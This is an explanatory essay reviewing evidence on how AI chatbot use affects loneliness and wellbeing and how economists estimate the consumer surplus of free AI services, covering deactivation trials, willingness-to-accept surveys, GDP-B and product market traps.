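People miss prompts when they are driving, concentrating or enjoying themselves. Suppose Carol gets ten prompts, six when she is alone and would rate her mood 5, and four when she is with friends and would rate it 8. Her true average is 6.2, but if she misses half the prompts that arrive when she is with friends, her measured average is 5.75. In a trial where giving up AI led people to see more of their friends, missed prompts like these would hide part of the improvement in their mood. Researchers can accept late answers, compare the answers with a diary of the same day, and give more weight to answers from the kinds of moments people tend to miss.

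People who do answer the prompts get tired of them. By the sixtieth prompt, some press the same number every time, or report fewer activities because each one brings more questions. Short questionnaires help, and a randomised trial offers some protection, since fatigue cancels out if both groups tire equally. Answering the questions may also change how people feel. Someone who reports every evening how lonely she is may start to notice it, or phone a friend. To measure this effect, a researcher can ask some participants every day and others only at the start and the end.

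The way people use a rating scale can also shift. After two weeks of seeing more people, Carol might rate an ordinary quiet evening as lonelier than she would have before. This leaves the U-index unaffected only if her good and bad ratings shift together. Behaviour provides a better check. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked participants at the end of a four-week trial whether they wanted to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot. Forty-four per cent did. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated their sadness when conversations ended at 65.6, against 35.9 for the rest.

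The same trial illustrates adaptation. Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. They randomly varied its warmth by adjusting the model's internal activations, a technique called steering. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. The warm versions also lifted mood more right after a chat, by 2.5 points on average, but that effect shrank from session to session. A one-day study would have overestimated both effects. People can get used to a product and still miss it when it's gone, so fading pleasure doesn't prove that the product has become worthless.

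Small events can change how people answer general questions about their lives. Kahneman and Krueger describe a study in which Norbert Schwarz left a dime on a photocopier for a randomly chosen half of his subjects to find. Those who found it reported being markedly more satisfied with their lives. When 218 women in Texas rated their lives twice, two weeks apart, the correlation between their two answers was only 0.59, against about 0.90 for repeated questions on earnings. Chance events such as finding a coin or having a sunny day average out in a large sample, so they add noise more than bias. Temperament is a larger problem because it explains much more of the variation in life satisfaction than circumstances do.

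People's ratings of how they feel during the day and of how satisfied they are with life both correlate with physical measures. In one study that Kahneman and Krueger cite, 228 people rated their happiness every 20 minutes during a working day, and the happier ones had less of the stress hormone cortisol. In another, people who were more satisfied with life caught fewer colds after researchers exposed them to the virus. The two kinds of rating can still give opposite results, because people judge their lives partly by how well they match their goals. For example, a student who struggles through a thesis without a chatbot may feel worse that month but be more satisfied with her life.

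### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026. They recruited them through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, have used it for at least a month, browse mainly with Chrome, and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The team randomly assigned 306 people to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. They had the comparison group stop for a day, instead of not at all, because they wanted to limit dropout and keep people from giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

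Participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity rather than company. About 84 per cent said productivity was their most frequent use, and only 3.2 per cent of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Participants completed longer surveys before, during and at the end of the two weeks. On eleven other days they reported their mood, how many people they had dealt with, and how long they had spent socialising and working. Answering one survey a day relies more on memory than answering survey prompts at random times.

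| Outcome | Effect of 14 days off AI, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.099 | 0.028 |
| Feeling of social support | +0.104 | 0.015 |
| Frequency of meeting people in person | +0.183 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.137 | 0.053 |
| Number of interactions, daily surveys | +0.153 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising, daily surveys | +0.130 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working, daily surveys | −0.045 | 0.576 |
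| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.164 | 0.016 |

A fall in loneliness of 0.099 standard deviations would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. Mood and broader psychological well-being did not change significantly. The average rise in time spent socialising was not significant either, although Zhao and colleagues report a significant rise in their abstract. The gap between the groups in time spent socialising did grow significantly over the fortnight.

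In written comments, 41.5 per cent of the people who stopped using AI for two weeks described better social interactions, 42.3 per cent little or no change, and 8.8 per cent worse or mixed ones. About 8 per cent mentioned asking other people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as a family recipe or ideas from a colleague. This suggests how using AI for practical tasks could make people lonelier, by replacing the small requests that keep them in touch.

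The estimate for loneliness is uncertain. A p-value of 0.028 implies a standard error of about 0.045, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.19. The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.126, larger than the effect the trial found. If the true effect were 0.05, a trial this size would find a significant fall about one time in five, and only when chance pushed the estimate to 0.088 or more. Detecting an effect of 0.05 reliably would take about 4,000 people. Zhao and colleagues planned their sample to detect an effect of 0.3. They also did not adjust for testing both loneliness and mood, because they had named them in advance as separate hypotheses. A simple adjustment would double the p-value for loneliness to 0.056.

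The trial found no significant change in working time, but it may have missed a real one. If daily working time varies with a standard deviation of four hours, the result is compatible with anything from 49 minutes less work a day to 27 minutes more. Users in the survey by Bick and colleagues reported savings of about 27 minutes in an eight-hour day, so the trial can't confirm or rule out savings of that size.

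A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI sites, but Zhao and colleagues describe no block on phones, where the extension doesn't run. The extension also checked each ChatGPT account's list of recent conversations, so it could detect ChatGPT messages sent from any device. If someone used Gemini or Claude on a phone, the team would know only if the person admitted it. Among those who finished the trial, 81 per cent of the two-week group complied fully, compared with 92 per cent of the one-day group. If participants used AI when they were supposed to abstain, the measured effect would probably be too small.

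Selection could have biased the results in either direction. Carol, whose assistant saves her time worth about $43 a month, would happily have taken $40 a week to stop using it. A freelance translator who can't meet her deadlines without AI would have refused, and so would someone whose only confidant is a chatbot. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the people who value AI most. People who stopped for two weeks earned an $80 bonus if they complied, while those who stopped for a day earned $5.71. Some of the benefit may have come from looking forward to the money, or from keeping a difficult promise. Two weeks after the trial, the two-week group reported feeling more competent and in control of their lives.

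That follow-up reached 442 people, as 29 per cent of the trial's participants had dropped out. It reached 76 per cent of the two-week group but only 66 per cent of the one-day group. The lasting effect would shrink by half if the 110 people who left the one-day group were a quarter of a standard deviation less lonely than those who stayed, perhaps because they had busier social lives, and those who left the two-week group were as lonely as those who stayed. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the results from the end of the two weeks to allow for dropout and got similar estimates, but reweighting can correct only for differences that the surveys recorded.

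The effect's persistence is also puzzling. Among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not differ significantly between the groups after the trial. If the effect lasted, it was probably because people formed new habits, such as ringing a friend, and not because they used AI less.

### Trials that give people a chatbot

In a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. As they describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, they randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open conversations. The team recruited 2,539 people and 981 finished, according to Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*.

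By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average and also socialised slightly less. But Fang and colleagues point out that every group had a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could explain both shifts. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on it more. Because they chose how long to talk, this comparison, like any survey of heavy and light users, can't show that the extra time caused these differences.

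Fang and colleagues found that people who used either voice were less lonely than text users who spent the same time chatting. This comparison may be biased because the format changed how long people chatted, from 4.35 minutes a day with text to 6.16 with the engaging voice. A person who types for ten minutes a day is therefore probably a keener user than one who talks for ten minutes. If keen users tend to be lonelier, text would look worse even if the format had no effect on loneliness. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, regardless of how long they chatted, would avoid this bias.

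Kirk and colleagues varied the amount of contact, but they did not randomly assign people to a month of chats or a single one. They did randomly assign people to warm or cold chatbots, and found no difference in emotional health after four weeks. The interval of −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations rules out all but small effects. People assigned to emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

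Results depend heavily on what the comparison group does instead. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, gave 2,302 British adults a 20-minute chat with GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. Some discussed their health, career or relationships, and others their hobbies. About three-quarters of those who got personal advice said they followed it, but two to three weeks later they felt no better than people who had talked about hobbies. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared 21 days of using the companion app Replika with 21 days of playing word games, to control for the effect of a pleasant daily task.

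*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 486 American students who had either an AI well-being app or no app for six weeks. The app's users became less lonely faster, and by the end they reported better moods, by 0.33 standard deviations. Negative feelings, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. Two of the researchers work for the app's maker and a third holds shares in it. The students without the app were given no substitute activity, so part of the gain could come from taking part in a study. The app was designed to send students back to other people, for example by suggesting that they compliment someone. That may explain why giving people this app reduced loneliness even though taking ChatGPT away also did.

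### Why heavy users look worse off

Trials last weeks, but people may use chatbots for years. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept using it more intensely, more for companionship or more to confide had lower well-being at the second survey, even after adjusting for well-being at the first. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for most of the link.

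Although the study lasted a year, it doesn't clearly establish the order of events. Use at the first survey predicted well-being a year later only indirectly, through use at the second survey, which people reported at the same time as their well-being and their time with others. Someone who became depressed, withdrew from friends and then turned to a chatbot would produce the same pattern as someone whom the chatbot had drawn away from friends. The sample also changed, because people with lower well-being were more likely to return and the heaviest users were less likely to. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this with a model of who returned, but the correction can't account for unmeasured motives.

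Surveys that compare daily use with depression at a single moment are even weaker evidence. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 adults are depressed and that AI has no effect on depression. Depressed people sleep badly and may find a chatbot easier to face than a friend, so half of them use one every day, compared with a fifth of everyone else. Of the 230 daily users, 50 are depressed, or 22 per cent, compared with 6.5 per cent of the other 770 people. Depression is more than three times as common among daily users, even though AI didn't cause it. Redundancy or divorce could produce the same pattern by making people depressed and giving them more time to use a chatbot. Even if the heaviest users are the most depressed, this doesn't show that AI is the cause, because the most depressed people may turn to AI the most.

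The trial by Zhao and colleagues provides a rough test of whether long daily use makes people lonely. If it does, those who used AI most each day should have gained most from stopping. They did not, but the estimate is imprecise, and people who had held an account for longer did gain more. A better test would randomly assign existing users to a limit of 15 minutes a day, an hour a day or no limit, then compare the groups as assigned, whether or not everyone kept to their limit.

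## Putting a price on free AI services

Zhao and colleagues paid people $40 a week to stop using AI, and recruited only those willing to accept that sum. Some of them would have stopped for $5, while other users would have turned down $400. To value a free service, economists need to know how the smallest payment people would accept to give it up varies across all its users. They find out by offering different people different amounts.

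### One offer, yes or no

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, offered American Facebook users money to give up the site for a month. Each person received only one offer, between $1 and $1,000, so they could not bargain or be influenced by an earlier sum. People also find it easier to accept or refuse an offer than to name a price for something they have never bought.

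If Carol, the hospital receptionist, refuses $20, a researcher learns only that she would want more than that. But because the offers are random, the people offered $20 are like the people offered $100 in every other respect. The share who accept at each price therefore shows how many users would settle for that sum or less. Researchers fit a smooth curve through those shares, usually a logit:

P(accept an offer of *p* dollars) = L(*a* + *b* ln *p*), where L(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

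The function L turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The slope *b* determines how quickly acceptance rises with the offer, and *a* sets the general level of acceptance. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the price, going from $10 to $20 changes the input to L by the same amount as going from $100 to $200.

The median valuation is the offer that half the users accept. L equals one half when its argument is zero, so

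median = exp(−*a*/*b*)

The mean is the area under the curve of refusals:

mean = ∫ [1 − L(*a* + *b* ln *p*)] d*p*, from 0 to a cap

To see why, take three users who would need $5, $20 and $95 to give up a service, an average of $40. All three refuse offers below $5, two refuse offers between $5 and $20, and one refuses offers between $20 and $95. The area is 5 × 1 + 15 × ⅔ + 75 × ⅓, which is also 40. Researchers can't test unlimited offers, so they stop at a cap, usually their highest offer. This counts anyone who would need more than the cap as needing exactly the cap.

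Two other designs can be used to check values from yes-or-no offers. In the first, people state the lowest sum they would accept to give up a service, and the researcher then draws a sum at random. If the draw is at least as high as their figure, they receive the amount drawn and give up the service. They gain nothing by misstating their figure, because it decides only whether the deal goes ahead. In the second, people see short lists of services and sums of money and pick the item they would mind losing most and the one they would mind losing least. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers found that the random draw gave values for Facebook that did not differ significantly from those of the yes-or-no offers. The values from the lists had a correlation of 0.911 with those from yes-or-no surveys.

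### Selling and buying

These offers measure willingness to accept (WTA), the smallest payment for which people would give up something they have. Researchers could instead ask about willingness to pay (WTP), the most people would spend to get something. WTA is the natural choice for a service people already use, because it is the payment that would leave them no worse off without it. WTP suits something they don't have, such as a premium plan.

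Surveys usually find that the amount people would accept to give up a good (WTA) is much higher than the amount they would pay for it (WTP). *What AI is actually worth*, a blog post by stevenc81, cites a 2002 review by Horowitz and McConnell in which the average ratio was about 7 to 1. One reason is that people can't pay more than they have, but nothing limits what they can ask for. People also tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. Users of free services are also not used to paying, and some protest at the idea by giving a very low figure, so WTP can understate what a free service is worth to them.

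stevenc81 divides the Stanford valuation of generative AI, described below, by seven and gets about $17 a month. That correction is too crude. It applies an average over many kinds of goods to one particular service, and it assumes that WTP is the true value and WTA an inflated version of it. If a government were thinking of banning chatbots, their users would be facing a real loss and WTA would be the right measure. The case for WTP is stronger when the question is how much better off people are than in 2021, when nobody had a chatbot to lose. A study that reported both would show how much of the value comes from reluctance to part with something familiar.

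One advantage of WTA is that it already accounts for what users pay. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, points out that people who give up a product also stop paying for it, and will subtract that saving from the amount they ask for. If a subscriber values an assistant at $100 a month and pays $20, she should accept $80 to give it up, which is her consumer surplus.

### What real money adds

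People's answers to an imaginary offer can be wrong because no real money is at stake. Economists call this error hypothetical bias, and they test for it by offering some people the same choice with real money. *Testing hypothetical bias in a choice experiment* tested for it with mandarin oranges. In a university laboratory, 104 people received money and bought real fruit, while 212 others imagined doing so. Online, 500 people made the imaginary choice, and another 500 made it after reading a script meant to discourage careless answers.

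Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered people money to give up Facebook for a month and told them that they would carry out the choice of one respondent in every 200. If that person had accepted the offer, the researchers paid them at the end of the month, after checking that they had stayed off the site. Because any answer might count, respondents had good reason to answer truthfully. The median user wanted $48.49 for a month without Facebook in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017. The 95 per cent confidence intervals were about $32 to $72 and about $27 to $52, so the apparent fall may be due to chance.

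A later study, run with Facebook's owner, Meta, covered 40,000 people in 13 countries and gave each a one-in-fifty chance of being selected. About 800 people were selected, 400 of whom had chosen to deactivate their accounts. In slides from May 2025, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported a median value of $31 a month, ranging from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway.

The slides also report that real offers produced higher valuations of Facebook than hypothetical ones. This makes sense, because it is easier to tell a survey that you would give up Facebook for $20 than to agree when someone will check your account. Hypothetical bias in a WTA survey could therefore make a free service look less valuable than it is. People asked what they would pay tend to overstate the value instead, promising money they wouldn't spend.

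Nobody in the Stanford surveys of generative AI was paid to give it up. Real payments would cost only about $4,000 for 2,000 people, with the same range of offers and a one-in-fifty chance of selection. Checking that people had stopped would be much harder, because AI tools are on phones, in search engines and inside office software, whereas Facebook is one site with one account. Zhao and colleagues had the same difficulty with phones.

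### What Americans say generative AI is worth to them

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed 1,491 American users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. They recruited them through Prolific, the paid-research website that Zhao and colleagues also used. The survey offered each person $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500 to go without AI tools for a month, starting the next morning. To get a national total, the economists multiplied the mean by twelve and by the number of users:

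total surplus = mean WTA × users × 12

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median WTA per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Mean WTA per month, capped at $500 | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Users aged 18–64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Two passages in the paper give the first median as $2.27 a month instead of $3.39. The median rose fivefold if the lower figure is right, and a little more than threefold if the higher one is. The mean rose by only 27 per cent, so the growth in value between the two surveys depends heavily on whether one uses the median or the mean.

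Of the $56 billion increase in the total, $31 billion comes from higher valuations, $19 billion from more users and $5 billion from the two together. The user numbers come from a separate survey by Bick and colleagues and are out of date. The July 2025 total uses the 48 per cent adoption rate from early that year, but the rate in the same survey was 52 per cent in May and 55 per cent in August. With a rate of 54 per cent, the July total would be about $131 billion. The March total uses a rate from November 2025, so it is probably a little low too.

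Nguyen puts the total for July 2026 at $183 billion, 58 per cent more than a year earlier. Individual valuations fell slightly between March and July, so the total rose over those months only because the number of users grew.

How often people use AI predicts its value to them better than anything else the survey measured. After adjusting for other characteristics, the median valuation was $36.90 a month higher among regular users than among infrequent users. Men valued AI more than women did, and older users valued it more than younger ones did. Income was only weakly related to valuations, so the objection that dollar measures give more weight to the rich is weaker for AI than it might be for other goods within a single country. The objection matters much more in comparisons between countries, as the gap between Romania and Norway suggests.

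The median of $11.48 a month, or $138 over twelve months, is lower than the medians for older digital services. In a 2017 survey with no real payments, Americans wanted a median of $17,530 to go a year without any search engine, $8,414 without email and $322 without social media. The comparison is rough, because going without something for a year can hurt more than going without it for twelve separate months.

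Estimates of the value of individual free services can't simply be added together. The figures for search engines, email and maps total almost $30,000 a year, most of a modest salary. People who lose one service can fall back on the others, which isn't possible if they lose all of them at once. The surplus from AI can't simply be added to the total either, because if people now ask a chatbot what they used to ask Google, some of that surplus has moved over from search.

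### How the cap sets the total

The published mean and median are enough to reconstruct the fitted curve for March 2026. They imply that *a* is about −1.00 and *b* about 0.41, which gives these refusal rates:

| Offer for a month without AI | Share who refuse, on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| $1 | 73% |
| $10 | 51% |
| $20 | 44% |
| $50 | 35% |
| $100 | 29% |
| $200 | 24% |
| $500 | 18% |

The curve is very flat. Raising the offer from $10 to $500 reduces the share who refuse only from about half to under a fifth, and the curve keeps falling slowly beyond that. For large offers, the share who refuse is roughly proportional to *p*^−*b*. If *b* is 1 or less, the area under the curve grows without limit as the cap rises, so the uncapped mean is infinite. Each doubling of the cap adds more to the mean than the one before.

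| Cap on any one person's valuation | Mean per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $64 | $89 billion |
| $500 (published) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | $202 | $279 billion |
| $2,000 | $322 | $446 billion |
| Median in place of the mean | $11.48 | $16 billion |

The national total therefore depends largely on the highest offer the researchers chose. Almost half of the $124.50 comes from refusals in the $200 to $500 range, where the survey tested only the two end points. If the seven offers went out evenly, about 270 people received each one, and the sampling error in the mean is only about $13 either way, far less than the effect of changing the highest offer.

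Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the $500 cap conservative because 12 per cent of respondents refused even that much, and some of them must value AI more highly. But the curve overestimates the share refusing $500, putting it at 18 per cent. If this overestimate grew steadily from zero at $200, correcting it would lower the mean by about $8 and the total by about $11 billion.

Some of those who refused $500 may not value AI that highly. A freelance translator who would lose her clients might, but others may have refused because they distrusted the offer, disliked the idea of selling access, or barely looked at the sum. If about a quarter of people answered without regard to the amount, half of them saying yes and half no, 12 per cent would refuse $500 even if nobody valued AI that highly. Removing such answers would lower the mean to about $85 and the total to about $117 billion. Nearly everyone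 passed the survey's attention check, so outright carelessness is unlikely, but people can read a question carefully and still respond to a hypothetical $500 as they would to a hypothetical $100.

The median doesn't depend on the cap. stevenc81 points out that using it would cut the total to $16 billion, and takes the gap between the median and the mean as a sign that a few enthusiasts are pulling the mean up. But the median is the wrong statistic for a national total. If 51 people out of 100 value a service at nothing and 49 value it at $1,000, the median is zero, yet the service is worth $49,000 to the group in total. It would be fairer to report the median, the mean and the share refusing the top offer, and to show the total at several caps.

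### Who answered, and what they had in mind

People who take surveys on Prolific are probably more comfortable online than most Americans, and perhaps keener on AI. The economists reduce this problem by surveying only AI users and taking the number of users from another source, but that doesn't help if the users on Prolific are keener than other users. In the March survey, 44 per cent described themselves as regular users. Suppose regular users value AI at $200 a month and the rest at $65, which gives roughly the published mean. If regular users are really 30 per cent of all users, the mean falls to about $106 and the total to $146 billion. On the other hand, people who fill in surveys for small payments may be more willing than most to give up AI for $10, which would make the estimate too low.

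Almost half of the respondents used AI in their jobs, which complicates the figures further. Carol might refuse $200 because her manager now expects twice as many patient letters from her, and without AI she would have to write them all by hand. Her refusal then reflects how much her job depends on AI, and part of the benefit goes to the hospital, where it may already be counted in its output. In the paper's regressions, people who used AI for work were 6.7 percentage points less likely to accept an offer than others who used it equally often. If that gap applied to every offer up to $500, it would be worth at most $33 a month per work user, or about 13 per cent of the total. The share due to work is probably larger, because many people use AI often only because of their jobs.

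The wording of the question may have lowered valuations. In the body of the paper, the question is about giving up "all AI tools", but the wording in the appendix questionnaire is "any AI tool like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot". Anyone who took that to mean a single tool would have accepted very little money to give it up. People may also forget the AI built into search results and customer service.

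Median valuations vary widely between surveys. In December 2024, a smaller survey of 502 people found a median of $0.52 a month for all generative AI tools. Preliminary results in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's slides, from surveys in December 2024 and March 2025, gave a median of $25 for ChatGPT alone. Losing every AI tool can't be a smaller loss than losing one, so the surveys must have differed in whom they asked or how they asked.

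Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge most of these difficulties. They mainly reply that any bias probably stays about the same from one survey to the next, so changes over time are more reliable than levels. This argument works for the bias from imaginary money but less well for the mix of people, since the 17 million users added between the surveys are probably more casual than earlier users.

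They also argue that the total may be too low. It leaves out valuations above $500 and counts only people aged 18 to 64. People may also value a year of access to AI at more than twelve times a month's access, because they can put things off for a month. The total omits the profits of AI companies and any effects on people other than the user, such as faster scientific discovery. It also omits costs such as addiction or lost skills, which would lower it.

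### What people actually pay

Few Americans pay for AI themselves. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, examined card records covering 174 million consumers and found that 2.9 per cent were paying for a product from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI in April 2026, nearly all on plans costing $30 a month or less. In the March Stanford survey, 25.5 per cent had a paid subscription.

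Much of that gap comes from counting different things. The survey covers only people who use AI, while the card data cover all consumers. If 56 per cent of adults use AI, the survey's figure corresponds to about 14 per cent of adults. The survey also includes employer-paid subscriptions and paid plans for any AI tool, including image generators and coding assistants. Egan and colleagues count only personal payments and concentrate on the four companies. A subscription bought through an app store may also appear on a statement as a payment to the store.

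Other estimates of the share of people who pay for AI themselves are somewhat higher than the card data suggest. PYMNTS's *AI Power Users Spend Like Small Businesses* (2026) finds that 4.5 per cent of American consumers pay for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The University of Warwick's *UK consumer spending on AI now over £1 billion per year* (2026), which includes estimates of app-store purchases, puts the British share at about one adult in twenty. Even if employers paid for half of the subscriptions in the Stanford survey, about 7 per cent of adults would be paying for their own. That is still higher than the other estimates, which suggests that the Prolific sample contains more enthusiasts than the population of users.

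stevenc81 takes the argument much further. About 94 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users don't pay $20 a month for it, he argues, so they can't really value it at $124.50. But those users already have a free version. The $20 buys only what the paid plan adds, such as higher limits or a better model. Carol might value the free assistant at $50 a month and the paid one at $55, and would be right not to spend $20 on a $5 improvement. The low rate of payment shows that the free versions are good enough for most people, and hardly limits what those versions are worth.

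The card data help explain why users keep so much of the benefit. Only 20 to 45 per cent of subscribers to the major providers are still subscribed a year later, and switching rises when a company releases a new model. Egan and colleagues fitted a model of consumer choice to these purchases and found that people care much more about having AI than about which company provides it. The Stanford survey also found no significant difference in valuations between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A company that can easily lose its customers to a rival can't charge them anything close to the full value of its service. If one company built a model that the others couldn't match, it could charge more, and some of the surplus would become revenue.

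Caoui (2025) instead used people's choices between answers from two AI models, made without knowing which model was which. Improvements between 2024 and 2025 raised surplus per user by 38 to 54 per cent, or $37.40 to $52.90 a month. Dividing the dollar increases by the percentages gives a starting value of about $98 a month, the same as the first Stanford mean. The dollar figures were probably scaled to the Stanford survey, and if so they aren't independent evidence for its estimate. The percentages are more useful because they come from people's preferences between answers shown side by side.

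### Valuing a service by the time people give it

Before choice experiments became cheap to run, economists tried to infer the value of free services from the time people spent on them. Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow proposed this in 2006 for the internet, which took up a tiny share of household spending but a large share of leisure time. In Becker's model, people who spend an hour online give up other uses of that hour, so the time they spend there indicates how much they value the internet.

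For a free service, a simplified version of the calculation is

surplus ≈ *w* × *t* / (*σ* − 1)

where *t* is the time spent on the service, *w* is the value of an hour, and *σ* measures how sharply people cut back when the service costs them more time or money. If *σ* is 2, a 1 per cent rise in the full cost reduces use by 2 per cent. A high *σ* means that people have good alternatives, and the surplus is small.

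If Carol uses her assistant for 20 minutes a week, she spends about an hour and a half a month on it, worth $29 at her wage. Her monthly surplus is $29 if *σ* is 2, $58 if it is 1.5 and $14 if it is 3. If *σ* is 1 or less, the surplus is infinite, for the same reason that the uncapped mean was. The estimate again depends on how people would behave at prices that nobody has observed.

Measuring value by time spent suits services that people use for enjoyment. Erik Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh used this method to compare free internet services with television and found a larger annual gain from the internet services, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues report. It also suits companion chatbots, though it would count three hours of compulsive chatting as three hours of value.

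The formula can give the wrong sign for an assistant that saves time. Suppose a better model handles Carol's paperwork in ten minutes a week instead of twenty, and she has the same number of forms to fill in. She is better off, but the formula halves her surplus. A choice experiment would probably record a gain, because she would want more money than before to go back to doing the forms by hand.

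The time-based method can draw on time diaries that go back decades, whereas nobody ran choice experiments on television in the 1950s. If the American Time Use Survey adds its planned questions on AI, the method could also provide a rough check on the Stanford figures, but only for uses that people enjoy for their own sake.

### From surplus to GDP-B

A total in dollars can go alongside GDP. In the version of GDP-B that is easiest to calculate, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab adds the payment that people would need for giving up free goods to what they spend in the market:

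*T* = *p*·*q* + *m*

Here *p*·*q* is the value of market goods, which the economists set equal to GDP, and *m* is the total compensation. Growth in GDP-B between two years is *T*₁/*T*₀, divided by the rise in prices. The economists show that this growth rate approximates what a statistical office would get if it included new free goods in its usual index of GDP. To include them directly, the office would have to estimate each good's reservation price, the price at which nobody would want it, for the year before the good existed.

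A service with a price of zero can still be valuable. Carol uses her free assistant until one more question isn't worth the trouble, so the value of her last question is about zero. But *m* is the payment for losing all of the questions, including the ones that saved her an evening. Users also give up data and attention to use free services. People should already have allowed for that when they answered, since giving up the service would also spare them the adverts, provided that they know what they are giving away.

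National accounts require everything consumed to have been produced, which raises the harder question of where the production of free services takes place. Paul Schreyer, then chief statistician at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, suggested that households produce them by combining free digital goods with their own time and equipment. As in Becker's model, the household is a small factory, here with an AI assistant among its tools. This approach would record the surplus in a separate account for household production and leave the main accounts unchanged.

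The lab estimates that including Facebook would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth from its launch in 2004 to 2017. By the same arithmetic, the published surplus from AI rose by $67 billion from July 2025 to July 2026, so in an economy of roughly $31 trillion, AI alone would have made GDP-B grow about 0.2 points faster than GDP. Using the median instead of the mean gives a rise of only $12 billion, or 0.04 points, between July 2025 and March 2026.

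Either figure could go into a dashboard, but a statistical office would have to fix the cap, the question and the panel in advance and keep them the same every year. It would also have to decide how to allow for addiction and harm to other people, which *m* does not include. It could not add the value of the time AI saves, because people like Carol have already included that value in the sum they ask for.

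## Checking whether private value is a social gain

A person can truthfully ask for money to give up a product and still be worse off because the product exists. Suppose ten equally good candidates apply for a job worth $5,000 to whoever gets it. All ten pay $20 for an AI tool that polishes their applications, so each still has a one-in-ten chance, worth $500. If one of them gave up the tool while the other nine kept it, her chance would fall to 6 per cent, worth $300. She would lose $200 and save $20, so she would want at least $180 to stop using it. A survey of all ten would find $1,800 of consumer surplus. But if nobody had the tool, each candidate would have the same one-in-ten chance and an extra $20. The tool has made the group $200 poorer, not counting any time it saved them or any help it gave the employer in choosing.

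### Three prices for TikTok

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) call this a product market trap, in which people choose to use a product they would prefer did not exist. In 2023 they looked for such traps by asking American college students who used TikTok three questions about going four weeks without it.

The researchers first asked students how much money they would need to deactivate their own TikTok account while everyone else kept theirs. The average was $55. When students were asked to suppose that all the other participating students at their university had also been offered money to deactivate, the average fell to $39, because TikTok is less useful when fewer friends are on it. Finally, students chose between leaving things as they were and deactivating every participant's account, including their own, with the others receiving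 just enough money to make up for it. On average, users would have paid $24 to have all the accounts deactivated.

These three answers are enough to work out what TikTok does to the average user. Take a campus where nobody uses it as zero:

| | Other students use TikTok | Other students have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| She uses it | −$24 | +$39 |
| She doesn't use it | −$79 | $0 |

The −$24 comes from the third question. Using TikTok while others do is worth $55 more than staying off it, so staying off it must be worth −24 − 55 = −$79. In general,

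price for leaving alone = value of the product existing, to a user − value of the product existing, to a non-user

or 55 = −24 − (−79). Whatever the others do, she is better off using TikTok, yet when everyone uses it she is $24 worse off than if nobody did. The usual measure of consumer surplus finds only the $55, because it compares her life now with being the only one left out.

For Instagram the three figures were $47, $37 and −$6. Bursztyn and colleagues found that 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would pay for the general switch-off, which means many users wanted to keep the platforms. Students who didn't use TikTok would have paid more to be rid of it, an average of $65. Including these non-users, the average student would pay $43, according to The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

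The general switch-off never took place. The researchers had told students that it would go ahead if two-thirds of their university signed up, and no university reached that share. Students who answered the same questions about Instagram put the chance of a switch-off at about 45 per cent, so they probably took the question seriously. Selection is a bigger problem, because only 57 per cent of the TikTok users agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and those who refused probably liked the platform more. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39 per cent said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed.

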